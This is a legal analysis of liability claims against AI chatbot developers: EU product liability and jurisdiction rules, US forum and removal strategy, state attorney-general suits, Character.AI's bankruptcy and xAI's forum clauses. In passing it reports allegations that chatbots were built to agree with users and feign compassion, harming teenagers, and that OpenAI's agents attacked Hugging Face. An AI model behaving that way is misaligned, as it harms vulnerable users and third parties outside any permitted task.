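A "substantial modification" can bring an older chatbot under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new danger or increase an existing one. Software updates can qualify, and so can an AI system's continued learning. The family could argue that replacing the underlying model is such a change, or that each new model is a new product. The company could answer that it always planned to upgrade the model,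 which might defeat the first argument, but the family could then ask what it did to prepare for the risks.

### Proving that a chatbot is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including how children might misuse it. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be a complete defence. The company also remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce after release.

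The family still has to prove the defect, the illness and the link between them. Its biggest difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence, such as safety tests, internal warnings and the instructions that shape the chatbot's behaviour. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents and explain them clearly. The judge can limit the order to protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant, which could include the teenager's medical records.

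Article 10 also allows the court to presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove:

- The product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- It is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- It is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- A defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
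- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most useful to the family, because a claimant can rely on it without explaining how the AI system works. The presumption about safety rules could connect the claim to the AI Act, which bans systems that exploit people's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. If the AI Office found that the company had broken this ban, the family could argue that the court should presume the chatbot was defective. No court has decided whether the ban counts as a product safety rule for this purpose.

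Causation is likely to remain the hardest point. Psychological illness often has several causes, and the company will look for others in the teenager's life. Courts are supposed to judge what damage is typical mainly from similar cases. Few courts have decided a chatbot case, so the presumption based on typical damage will help early claimants less than later ones.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That will be difficult for developers whose own researchers have published work on chatbots that agree too readily with users. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The company's terms cannot exclude or cap its liability.

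### Whether the Dublin subsidiary is liable

The San Francisco parent developed the chatbot and is its manufacturer. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 of the directive lets the injured person also claim from certain companies that brought the product to Europe. A European defendant is useful because its assets are easier to reach. But the directive was written largely with physical goods in mind, so it is not obvious whether those companies include a subsidiary that signs contracts for an online service.

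| Role | Who has it | Does the Dublin subsidiary fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops the product, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it | Possibly, if it offers the chatbot as its own |
| Importer | Whoever first supplies a product from outside the EU on the EU market | Probably |
| Authorised representative | Whoever has the manufacturer's written mandate to act for it on specified tasks | Only if the parent has appointed it |
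| Fulfilment service provider | A company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching | No |
| Distributor | Any other supplier in the chain | Yes, if it is not the importer |

The family's best argument is that the subsidiary is the importer. The directive's definition of supply includes providing a product for use, free or paid, and the subsidiary is the company that promises Europeans the service. The company could reply that nothing crosses a border as a shipment does, and that the parent supplies the chatbot directly from its own servers while the subsidiary only handles contracts. The family's reading fits the directive's purpose better, since the aim of recital 37 is to give injured people an enforceable claim when the manufacturer is abroad. The directive does not yet apply, so no court has ruled on the question.

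The parent might unintentionally make its Dublin subsidiary liable for injuries if it appointed the subsidiary as its representative under the AI Act, because recital 37 mentions representatives appointed under product safety and market surveillance laws. The company could still object that the mandate covers the model and not the chatbot built on it.

If the subsidiary is only a distributor, the family can ask it to name either a liable company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the product. The subsidiary becomes liable itself if it does not answer within a month. The family should send this request before suing, because even an evasive answer may show which company did what.

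If an Italian app maker had built the chatbot on the example company's model, the app maker would be the manufacturer and the example company would be a component manufacturer. The teenager could claim the full amount from either if the model was defective and had made the app defective.

### Suing in Milan

The family can rely on Article 7(2) of Brussels I bis to sue the Dublin subsidiary. In a 2009 case about contaminated fertiliser, the Court of Justice held that harm from a defective product takes place where the initial damage occurred during normal use. The teenager used the chatbot and became ill in Milan, so a court there can hear the claim.

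Article 7(2) also covers the place of the event that caused the damage. In *Kainz* (2014), a case about a faulty bicycle, the court decided that this place is where the manufacturer made the product. That does not help the family, since the company designed the chatbot in California and trained its model in Texas.

For defendants from outside the EU, such as the San Francisco parent, Italian law applies much the same test, so the Milan court should be able to hear both claims. The company might argue that a psychological illness, unlike a car crash, has no clear place of origin. That argument would matter more if the teenager had moved between countries during those months.

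Rome II starts with the law of the victim's country, which here is Italy. If the company had not marketed the chatbot there, Article 5 would turn to the country where the victim acquired the product and then to the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the company had marketed it there. Where a product is marketed can be harder to decide for goods than for a chatbot. The EU Court of Justice's *Sentenza 5 novembre 2026* (2026), in a dispute between an Italian buyer and a German manufacturer, concerns whether a product is marketed where the customer buys it from a distributor or where a carrier delivers it. For a chatbot, these are usually the same place, unless a user hides their location to reach a product that the company does not offer in their country.

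The family could instead sue the subsidiary in Dublin, where it is domiciled. An Irish judge would still apply Italian liability law, including its presumptions, but would use Irish procedure. Irish courts have long ordered more disclosure than Italian ones, but the family would risk high legal costs. The new disclosure rules give the family less reason to take that risk.

### Which countries have adopted the new rules

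A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, so the date Italy changes its law matters to the family. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished their legislation. Twelve countries had drafts, including Italy, Germany and the Netherlands. Seven others, including Ireland and France, had started work but published no draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

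The German Bundestag passed its product liability bill in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will probably be late, because its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

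In Italy, a parliamentary committee was still hearing experts on the draft decree in mid-September (Radio Radicale, *Commissione Giustizia della Camera*, 2026). If Italy misses the deadline, the family cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. An Italian judge would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. That could help with the meaning of "product" but probably could not create new presumptions. The family might then have a separate claim against the Italian state for any loss the delay caused.

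Another Italian draft, on harm from AI, could give the family an additional defendant. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* reports that it would let victims sue a company's insurer directly but would not require companies to have insurance. A claim against the insurer would therefore be worth only as much as the company's policy, if it has one.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let companies use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the directive. A family in Helsinki could therefore have a slightly stronger claim than one in Milan. The Milan family could not get the benefit of Finnish law by suing in Finland, because Italian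 law would still apply under Rome II.

### Why American claimants prefer state courts

The United States has no national product liability law, so an injury claim there usually depends on state law. Either a state or a federal court may be able to hear it. Large companies often prefer federal courts, but claimants have reasons to prefer state ones. In California, nine of the twelve jurors can decide a civil case, while a federal jury normally has to be unanimous. State judges can also develop their own state's law, while federal judges tend to be cautious about extending it, which matters when it is unclear whether the law treats a chatbot as a product.

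Google's attempt to move the Wolf River case to federal court is called removal. When a claim raises no federal legal question, a defendant can normally remove it only if no claimant is from the same state as any defendant. Even then, a company cannot remove the case on this ground if it, or another defendant the claimant has properly served, is a citizen of the state where the claimant sued. The reason is that a company hardly needs protection from local bias in its own state.

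For the example company, which has a Delaware charter and a San Francisco head office, the rules work out as follows:

| Who sues, and in which state court | Can the company move the case to federal court? |
|---|---|
| A Florida family, in Florida | Yes |
| A Florida family, in California | No, because California is the company's home |
| A California family, in California | No, because both sides are Californian |
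| The Milan family, in California | No, because California is the company's home |
| Users from many states, as a class, in California | Usually yes, if there are at least 100 of them and over $5 million is at stake |
| Iowa's attorney general under Iowa law, in Iowa | Usually no |

A claimant can therefore keep a case in state court by suing where the developer is at home, which also removes any dispute about personal jurisdiction. Delaware is riskier than California because the exception protects claimants only after they have served the home-state defendant, and the federal appeals court that covers Delaware lets a company that monitors court filings move the case to federal court before then. A claimant in Delaware can reduce this risk by serving the papers on the day of filing.

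For personal jurisdiction, courts usually look at where a limited liability company has its charter and head office, but for removal the company has the citizenship of every one of its owners. If an owner is itself a limited liability company, the court looks at that company's owners too. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which contracts with Grok users, has a Nevada charter, but if SpaceX owns all of it, it counts as a Texan company for removal. It could then move a Californian's case from Nevada state court to federal court. A Texan claimant could keep a case in state court anywhere, because both sides would be Texan.

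A state that sues under its own consumer law is best able to keep its case in its own courts. The Supreme Court has long held that a state is not a citizen of any state, so defendants cannot move the case to federal court on the usual ground that the parties are citizens of different states. In 2014 it held that companies could not use the rules for mass claims to remove a suit that a state brings on behalf of its residents. A state can lose this advantage by adding a claim under federal law. In 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, relying partly on the federal law on children's online privacy.

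The Milan family would gain from a California jury and from disclosure of documents in San Francisco, but a California court might decline to hear the case. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of patients in Norway and Sweden sued the Californian maker of allegedly defective heart valves. California's highest court agreed to put the cases on hold so that Scandinavian courts could decide them.

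The family can sue in Milan and still seek the parent's documents in California. US law allows a federal court to order a company in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign case, and the parent has its head office in San Francisco. The judge there can refuse or narrow the request. This route is slower than having one case, but it gives the family most of the benefit of an American lawsuit without the risk of losing the forum.

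### What American courts have decided about chatbots

The leading ruling came from a federal court, although the claimant could have sued in state court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son took his own life in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with an AI character on the service Character.AI. That October, Garcia sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Orlando. Google was also sued because of its close ties to Character Technologies, whose founders were former Google employees.

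In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This closely resembles the directive's distinction between software and information. She also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the product, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech.

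The ruling was important but has limited authority. It applied Florida law at an early stage, before the company had to answer the evidence. Garcia and families in other states settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury considered whether the design had caused the death.

Families suing OpenAI have mostly preferred California's state courts. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam took his own life in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August. They argued that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI had not warned them about its dangers and that it had been negligent. The Raines are Californians, so OpenAI could not move the case to federal court on the ground that the parties came from different states.

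Seven more suits followed in California's state courts that November. The claimants included families from Texas, Georgia and Florida, and a man from Canada. Some might have sued closer to home, but OpenAI could then have moved their cases to federal court. California also lets one judge take charge of similar suits from different counties. Claimants whose suits are coordinated this way don't have to prove the same facts about ChatGPT repeatedly, but one unfavourable ruling can affect them all.

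California courts may not treat ChatGPT as a product. In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles held that social media services were not products under product liability law, although families could still sue the companies for negligence. A month later a federal judge in Oakland considered the services feature by feature and let some of the product claims continue, so the state court was less favourable to plaintiffs on this question. The Raines also claim negligence, so they would still have a claim if their judge takes the Los Angeles view. Anyone preparing a similar case should first check the rulings of the judge coordinating the suits against OpenAI, since a decision there would affect far more claimants than *Garcia*.

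### The suits by state attorneys general

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all of them except Arizona's are Republicans, and that British Columbia had sued in September.

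The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion, which made people trust it, and then misled them about its safety. They avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product, because consumer protection law concerns what a company told people and how it treated them. They can also win an order or a penalty without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* compares the strategy to one that won $942 million from Meta.

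Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to that article and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

With separate suits, OpenAI has to defend itself before eight judges, who may disagree. A federal panel can gather similar federal cases before one judge, but not cases in state courts. OpenAI can contest each court's jurisdiction, since it is not at home in any of the eight states. It would probably lose, because the claims concern a service it offers to residents there, much like Ford's business in Montana.

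Some states want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI shows that these are aligned with human values, which is a weaker demand than their others. A Montana court can readily order OpenAI to stop misleading Montanans, but an order restricting research in San Francisco would have much less to do with deceiving consumers in Montana. OpenAI could object that such an order regulates conduct in another state.

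California's suit of 16 November 2026 is about a different kind of harm. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California does not have Montana's problem, because OpenAI has its head office and made many of the relevant decisions there.

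### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Claimants can lose their choice of court if the developer files for bankruptcy. Character Technologies did so in federal court in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court record cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company operated from California, but American companies may file where they are incorporated. Its Delaware incorporation, which had mattered little to injured users until then, determined where they would have to pursue the company.

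The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.ai filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes the claims by families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. The company cited high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

A bankruptcy filing in Delaware automatically stops lawsuits against the company in every state. Injured people have to submit claims in the bankruptcy case by a deadline the court sets, and may lose their claims if they miss it. The bankruptcy judge cannot try an injury or death claim. The federal district court in Delaware decides whether the trial happens there or in the federal district where the claim arose. A family that wants a state jury needs a judge's permission to continue an existing state case.

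The money available to pay a claim may matter more than where the claim is tried. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and a $20 million opening bid for its assets. In December, Character.AI reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid was over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Lenders with security over the assets are paid before injured users, who may recover only a fraction of what a jury would award. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually does not take over old claims. Liability insurance also matters, because a judge may let a lawsuit continue if the insurer would pay.

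The bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so a family with a new claim could still sue Google or the founders. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in the case of the drug maker Purdue Pharma that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against others without the claimants' consent. Google is a plausible defendant because the judge in *Garcia* accepted that a component maker might be liable. But a co-defendant can try to move a state case to federal court by arguing that it is related to the bankruptcy, which weakens the advantage of suing in state court.

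States are in a better position than families. An attorney general can continue a suit to protect the public and can obtain an order or have the court set a penalty, but must collect any money through the bankruptcy. On 14 October a large group of attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Kentucky, told the Delaware court that any sale had to address child safety and users' data (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). That court can attach conditions to a sale, so the states have a chance to influence how the chatbot's next owner runs it, even though the same forum limits what families can recover.

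## When the developer's own terms choose the court

A forum clause in the terms of service lets a developer choose the court before any harm occurs, while bankruptcy can move users' claims to its chosen court afterward. Most users accept the clause without reading it. The same terms often specify the governing law and limit users' right to sue as a group.

### What the main developers' terms require

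Some developers name a court for disputes. Others require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury and the loser has almost no right of appeal. Many terms also contain a class waiver, a promise not to join other users in one lawsuit.

The xAI row shows xAI's 2026 consumer terms. The other rows show the companies' terms as of 2025, so a claimant should check for changes.

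| Developer | Court for US users | Law | Arbitration | Class waiver | Consumers in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco, for disputes outside arbitration | California | Yes, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Yes | Separate terms without arbitration |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | California | No | No | Can sue at home |
| Google | Santa Clara County | California | Not for most services | No | Local law and courts |
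| Meta | Federal court in northern California, or San Mateo County | California | Not for Facebook, but yes for WhatsApp in the US and Canada | WhatsApp only | Local law and courts |
| xAI | Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas | Texas | Only if the court clause fails | Yes | Can sue at home |

A class waiver can matter more than the choice of court. Devin Rose alleges that xAI renewed a $30 monthly subscription to its SuperGrok chatbot three times against his wishes. Few people would sue alone over $90, so an enforceable waiver would probably end such a claim.

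Arbitration also has costs for companies, because they usually pay a fee for each case and claimants' lawyers can file thousands at once. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 demands. It brought the clause back in August 2026 with rules for handling mass claims in batches, according to PPC Land.

xAI has changed its approach more than once. The terms it invoked against Rose, who signed up in March 2025, required arbitration. By September 2025 they named courts in Tarrant County, and in April 2026 xAI added Wichita County.

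### When American courts enforce a clause

In *M/S Bremen v. Zapata* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that courts should enforce a forum clause unless the party resisting it shows that enforcement would be unreasonable. Courts still apply that test, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia did in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. *Bremen* involved two companies that had negotiated their contract, but *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991) applied much the same rule to passengers who had never bargained over the terms printed on their tickets.

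*Atlantic Marine Construction v. U.S. District Court* (2013) made forum-selection clauses even harder to resist in federal court. A Virginia builder had hired a Texas subcontractor for work in Texas under a contract that named Virginia courts, and the subcontractor sued in Texas. Judges deciding whether to move a case normally weigh the convenience of the parties and witnesses, and give some weight to the claimant's choice of court. The Supreme Court held that judges should consider neither when there is a valid clause. They may still consider public interests, such as how busy the courts are, but these will rarely be enough to prevent a transfer.

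The receiving court also applies its own state's rules for deciding which law governs, and this can change the outcome. In *Atlantic Marine*, the Supreme Court assumed that the clause was valid, so claimants usually do better by arguing that they never agreed to it.

A website's terms can bind users who have not read them if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice and the users do something that clearly shows agreement. Ticking a box next to the terms normally satisfies both requirements. A "sign-in wrap", which only displays a notice that users accept the terms by continuing, is riskier for the company.

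A forum clause that a user has accepted can still conflict with another law. In 2001 a California appeals court refused to enforce America Online's clause naming Virginia courts, because Virginia did not allow consumer class actions and California law did not let consumers waive the right to bring them.

Since 2022, a federal Act has also let people who allege sexual harassment reject arbitration clauses they accepted before the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a California federal judge applied the Act against SpaceX in an employee's case. People suing over Grok's sexualised images could argue that it covers them too, but it would not help them against a clause that names a court.

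Children can often cancel contracts under state law. A parent suing OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). That argument may not defeat a forum clause, because in 2012 an Illinois federal court held that teenagers could not reject the forum clause in Facebook's terms while continuing to use the site.

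### Consumers in the EU

EU law protects consumers from forum clauses whether or not they noticed the clauses. Articles 17 to 19 of Brussels I bis cover people who contract with a company for purposes outside their work, if the company directs its business to their country. Under Article 18, the consumer can sue at home or in the company's home country, while the company can sue the consumer only in the consumer's country. These rules apply even if the company is based outside the EU.

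Under Article 19, the parties can change these rules only by agreement, and only in three cases. They can agree on a court after the dispute has arisen, or give the consumer additional courts. They can also choose the courts of an EU country where both lived or were based when they made the contract, if that country's law allows it. A clause that sends a German user to court in San Francisco or Texas meets none of these conditions.

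The example company's German users can therefore sue the Dublin subsidiary in Germany over their contracts, even if the terms name another court. Aerenlund, the Dane who sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his eviction, could probably have sued in Denmark.

In 2018 the Court of Justice held that Max Schrems could use the consumer rule to sue Facebook's Irish company in Austria over his own contract, but not over claims that other users had transferred to him. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for work may also lose the rule's protection.

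The Unfair Contract Terms Directive gives consumers a second defence. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. In *Océano Grupo* (2000), the Court of Justice applied this rule to a clause naming the court in the seller's home city, and held that a judge can consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer doesn't raise it.

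A choice of foreign law can be unfair for a similar reason. In a 2016 case against Amazon, the court held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies. Consumers keep the mandatory protections of their home country's law whatever the clause says. Developers' separate European terms mostly reflect rights that users already have, so the wording matters less in Europe than in America.

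### People who never accepted the terms

The Dutch resident never accepted the example company's terms, so the forum clause does not bind the resident. For the same reason, the resident cannot rely on the EU's consumer rules and needs another basis for suing at home, such as the place of harm or the GDPR.

American courts sometimes hold people to a contract's forum clause even though they never agreed to it, for example if they sue to enforce the contract or are closely tied to someone who signed it. Neither applies to a person whose photograph a stranger altered. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) is suing xAI in California on behalf of three people whose real photographs were allegedly used to make child sexual abuse images. If the three never accepted xAI's terms, the clause choosing Texas courts should not bind them.

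A victim who has an account is in a weaker position, even if someone else caused the harm. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* that she argued X's terms did not apply because the case concerned images made without her consent, not her own use of X.

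The distinction makes sense, because someone joining a social network would hardly expect to be agreeing on which court will hear a claim over deepfakes. But companies write these clauses broadly, and the photographs used in deepfakes often come from the users' own posts on the same network. Jeffery Battle's defamation claim against Microsoft likewise went to arbitration under the company's terms, although it concerned a false statement about him rather than a fault in the service he received.

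### How xAI's Texas clause has fared

X's terms have directed lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI later adopted a similar clause for Grok. The results have depended mostly on which product's terms were at issue and what the claimant had seen or admitted seeing.

| Case | What the claimant had seen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doe v. X, November 2025 | Blue links to the terms, a banner during a month-long notice period, and press coverage of the change | Sent to Texas |
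| Taddeo-Waite v. X, November 2025 | Blue links between the sign-up buttons | Sent to Texas |
| St. Clair v. X.AI, June 2026 | Conceded having seen the terms | Sent from New York to Texas |
| Skaggs v. X.AI, 13 August 2026 | Grok's sign-up and chat screens, with grey and white notices at the bottom | Stayed in California |
| Deepfake class action, 28 September 2026 | A "Got it" notice on X, according to xAI; one claimant is not alleged to be an X user | Stayed in California |
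| Chen v. X, 15 October 2026 | A blue link near the sign-up button, then a "Got it" notice | Sent from New York to Texas |
| Rose v. X.AI, 22 October 2026 | Grok's sign-up screen | Stayed in California, with no arbitration |

St. Clair's concession left her without the argument that later worked in California. In July the New York judge refused to pause the transfer while St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to stop it, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

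xAI sued St. Clair in Texas almost as soon as she sued in New York, claiming that her New York suit breached the terms. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying". A claim like this can deter people with far less money from suing, because they risk having to defend a second lawsuit. The Texas court's order of 20 October 2026 is worth reading for anyone who expects a developer to use this tactic.

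A forum clause can also bind the company that wrote it. When X's terms still named California as the forum, X sued the campaign group Media Matters in Texas, Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters then sued X in San Francisco for breaking its own terms, according to The Texas Lawbook. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss or transfer that case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and/or Transfer* (2025)).

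Austin Skaggs, a Californian, accused xAI of passing Grok users' private questions to other companies. He argued only that xAI had never properly shown him the Texas clause, not that the clause was unfair. Judge Beth Labson Freeman examined the screens in detail.

The sign-up page had four buttons, for joining with X, email, Apple or Google. Below them were a line for existing users, some empty space, and then small grey text about the terms, with links in white. The judge reasoned that new users would choose a button and have no reason to read further. The white links also hardly stood out from the grey text, and the page's heading was white too.

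The chat screen had a similar notice at the bottom, far below the box where users type, and its links were not underlined. xAI had told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box, which the judge called "patently untrue".

The judge accepted that Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly for sensitive questions, but this was not enough without a conspicuous notice. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, xAI will probably contest the ruling on appeal.

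In *Rose*, Judge Noël Wise adopted this reasoning for the same sign-up page, so a successful appeal in *Skaggs* would weaken both rulings. Rose had chosen the email button, the second of four, so he had no reason to look further down. Wise had sent another case, *Trupia v. X*, to Texas in February 2026, but the claimant had not opposed the transfer.

The colour and position of a line of text decide whether a privacy suit stays in California. This is less arbitrary than it may seem, because xAI designed the page and could have added a checkbox. The rulings give future users little lasting protection, because xAI can fix the page quickly. The fallback to arbitration would not have helped xAI here, because it is part of the same terms that the users never accepted.

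The dispute over terms in the deepfake class action concerns X's terms more than Grok's. xAI told the court that three of the claimants had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms and had kept using X. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens and had not shown which screen each claimant saw. According to KQED, one claimant had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

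Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The claimants had strong arguments about missing evidence, and the fourth claimant had apparently never joined X, so the refusal does not establish that clicking a "Got it" button can never bind anyone.

In *Chen*, a New York judge accepted such a click as agreement. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that it should count, since the notice did not explain that clicking the button meant agreeing. Chen had no lawyer and did not dispute having clicked. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, suggests that a competent lawyer might have achieved a different result. X's evidence against Taddeo-Waite included an archived copy of its sign-up page from the Wayback Machine, but Taddeo-Waite had no lawyer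 either. X's wins in these two cases are therefore weaker evidence for its clause than they first appear.

### Judge shopping or one predictable court

X moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Bastrop, near Austin, in 2024. The move would explain a Texas clause, but X chose the Northern District of Texas, and Bastrop is in the Western District. Fort Worth, the seat of Tarrant County, is more than 200 miles from Bastrop. By contrast, Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) points out that Dell, Apple and Microsoft choose courts near their head offices.

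Goldman told KQED that X was doing "a form of judge shopping", choosing courts for the judges likely to favour it. In January 2026, ten of the Northern District's eleven active judges were Republican appointees, and the district assigns cases by the division where they are filed. Judge Reed O'Connor, who has heard several cases involving X, has owned shares in Musk's company Tesla.

Wichita County strengthens the criticism because, according to *Experts on X Corp.'s Antitrust Suit* (Casady, 2024), a 2022 order assigns every new case filed in the federal court's Wichita Falls division to O'Connor. xAI's suit against St. Clair has a Wichita Falls case number and went to him. Cases filed in Fort Worth can go to other judges, so the clause alone does not guarantee that O'Connor will hear a case.

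The outcomes are less clear evidence of bias. O'Connor dismissed *Doe* in February 2026 because he read the revenge porn statute as covering only images obtained by fraud or misrepresentation (Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*). Another judge might have read it the same way. X's choice of a court with no obvious practical reason for it is better evidence of its intentions than the rulings are.

There is a reasonable case for naming one court. In *Carnival*, the Supreme Court accepted that a company serving people from many places has an interest in limiting where they can sue it. A clause also saves both sides the cost of arguing about the forum, which may reduce prices. For a chatbot developer, naming one court lowers the risk that judges in several states will order incompatible changes to the same product. But courts in Austin would provide the same benefits, so they don't explain xAI's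 choice.

Transnational Litigation Blog argues that courts should still usually enforce X's clause if the company offers a plausible reason for it, such as having its lawyers in Dallas. Judges would damage the legal system if they began refusing to send cases to colleagues they considered biased. That is a good reason for caution, but accepting any plausible reason makes X's motive almost impossible to challenge, since no company would admit to judge shopping. Congress or the courts could address judge shopping more directly by requiring random assignment of cases across the whole district.

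X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth in 2025, alleging that the companies' deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones harmed competition. In *X Corp. v. Apple, Inc*, Judge Mark Pittman of the Northern District of Texas criticised the choice of court, finding that the case had "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. Apple sold phones and OpenAI offered ChatGPT there, but the same was true everywhere in the country.

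Pittman wrote that venue "is not a continental breakfast" and encouraged the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth. He still kept the case. Neither defendant had asked for a transfer by his deadline, and the federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, had made transfers very difficult.

That obstacle may be smaller now. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a Texas judge to send an antitrust case against Google to California (Bloomberg Law's *Split Fifth Circuit Sends Google Antitrust Lawsuit Out of Texas* (2026)). Google had asked for the transfer, but OpenAI and Apple had not asked for one in xAI's case against them. Apple has since settled, but xAI was still suing OpenAI in September, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*.

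### Checking whether a clause will hold

1. **Did the claimant accept any terms?** A person who never used the service is normally free to ignore them. For a user, find the version in force on the day of sign-up and the company named in it.
2. **Is the claimant a consumer in the EU?** If so, a clause that takes away the home court will almost certainly fail.
3. **What did the screen look like?** Save a copy, and ask the company to prove which version this user saw. A checkbox is strong evidence of agreement, while a faint notice far from the button is weak evidence. A claimant who admits having seen the terms loses this argument.
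4. **How did the company change the terms?** Check whether it notified users and what they had to click. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement under Maryland law because the company could rewrite it at will without effective notice.
5. **Does the clause cover this claim?** "Any dispute" reaches much further than disputes about using the service.
6. **Does another law override it?** Look at the claimant's age, rights that state law does not let people waive, and, for arbitration, any allegation of sexual harassment.
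7. **What would the claimant lose if it held?** A move from San Francisco to San José changes little, but a move to Texas may change the law and the judge, and a class waiver may make a small claim too expensive to bring.

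## Getting an order or judgment obeyed

A claimant who gets past the forum clause and wins still has to make the company pay or change its product. Most companies obey once they have run out of appeals, because they want to keep doing business in the country. If a company refuses, the winner needs help from courts or officials in a place where the company has money, staff or customers. How much those courts or officials can help depends on where they are and on whether the winner is a private claimant or a regulator.

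### Inside the EU

A civil judgment from one EU country can be enforced in another with few obstacles. Suppose the Dutch resident wins damages in the Netherlands against the example company's Dublin subsidiary. Under Brussels I bis, the resident can take the judgment and a standard certificate from the Dutch court straight to the Irish enforcement authorities, without first asking an Irish court to approve it.

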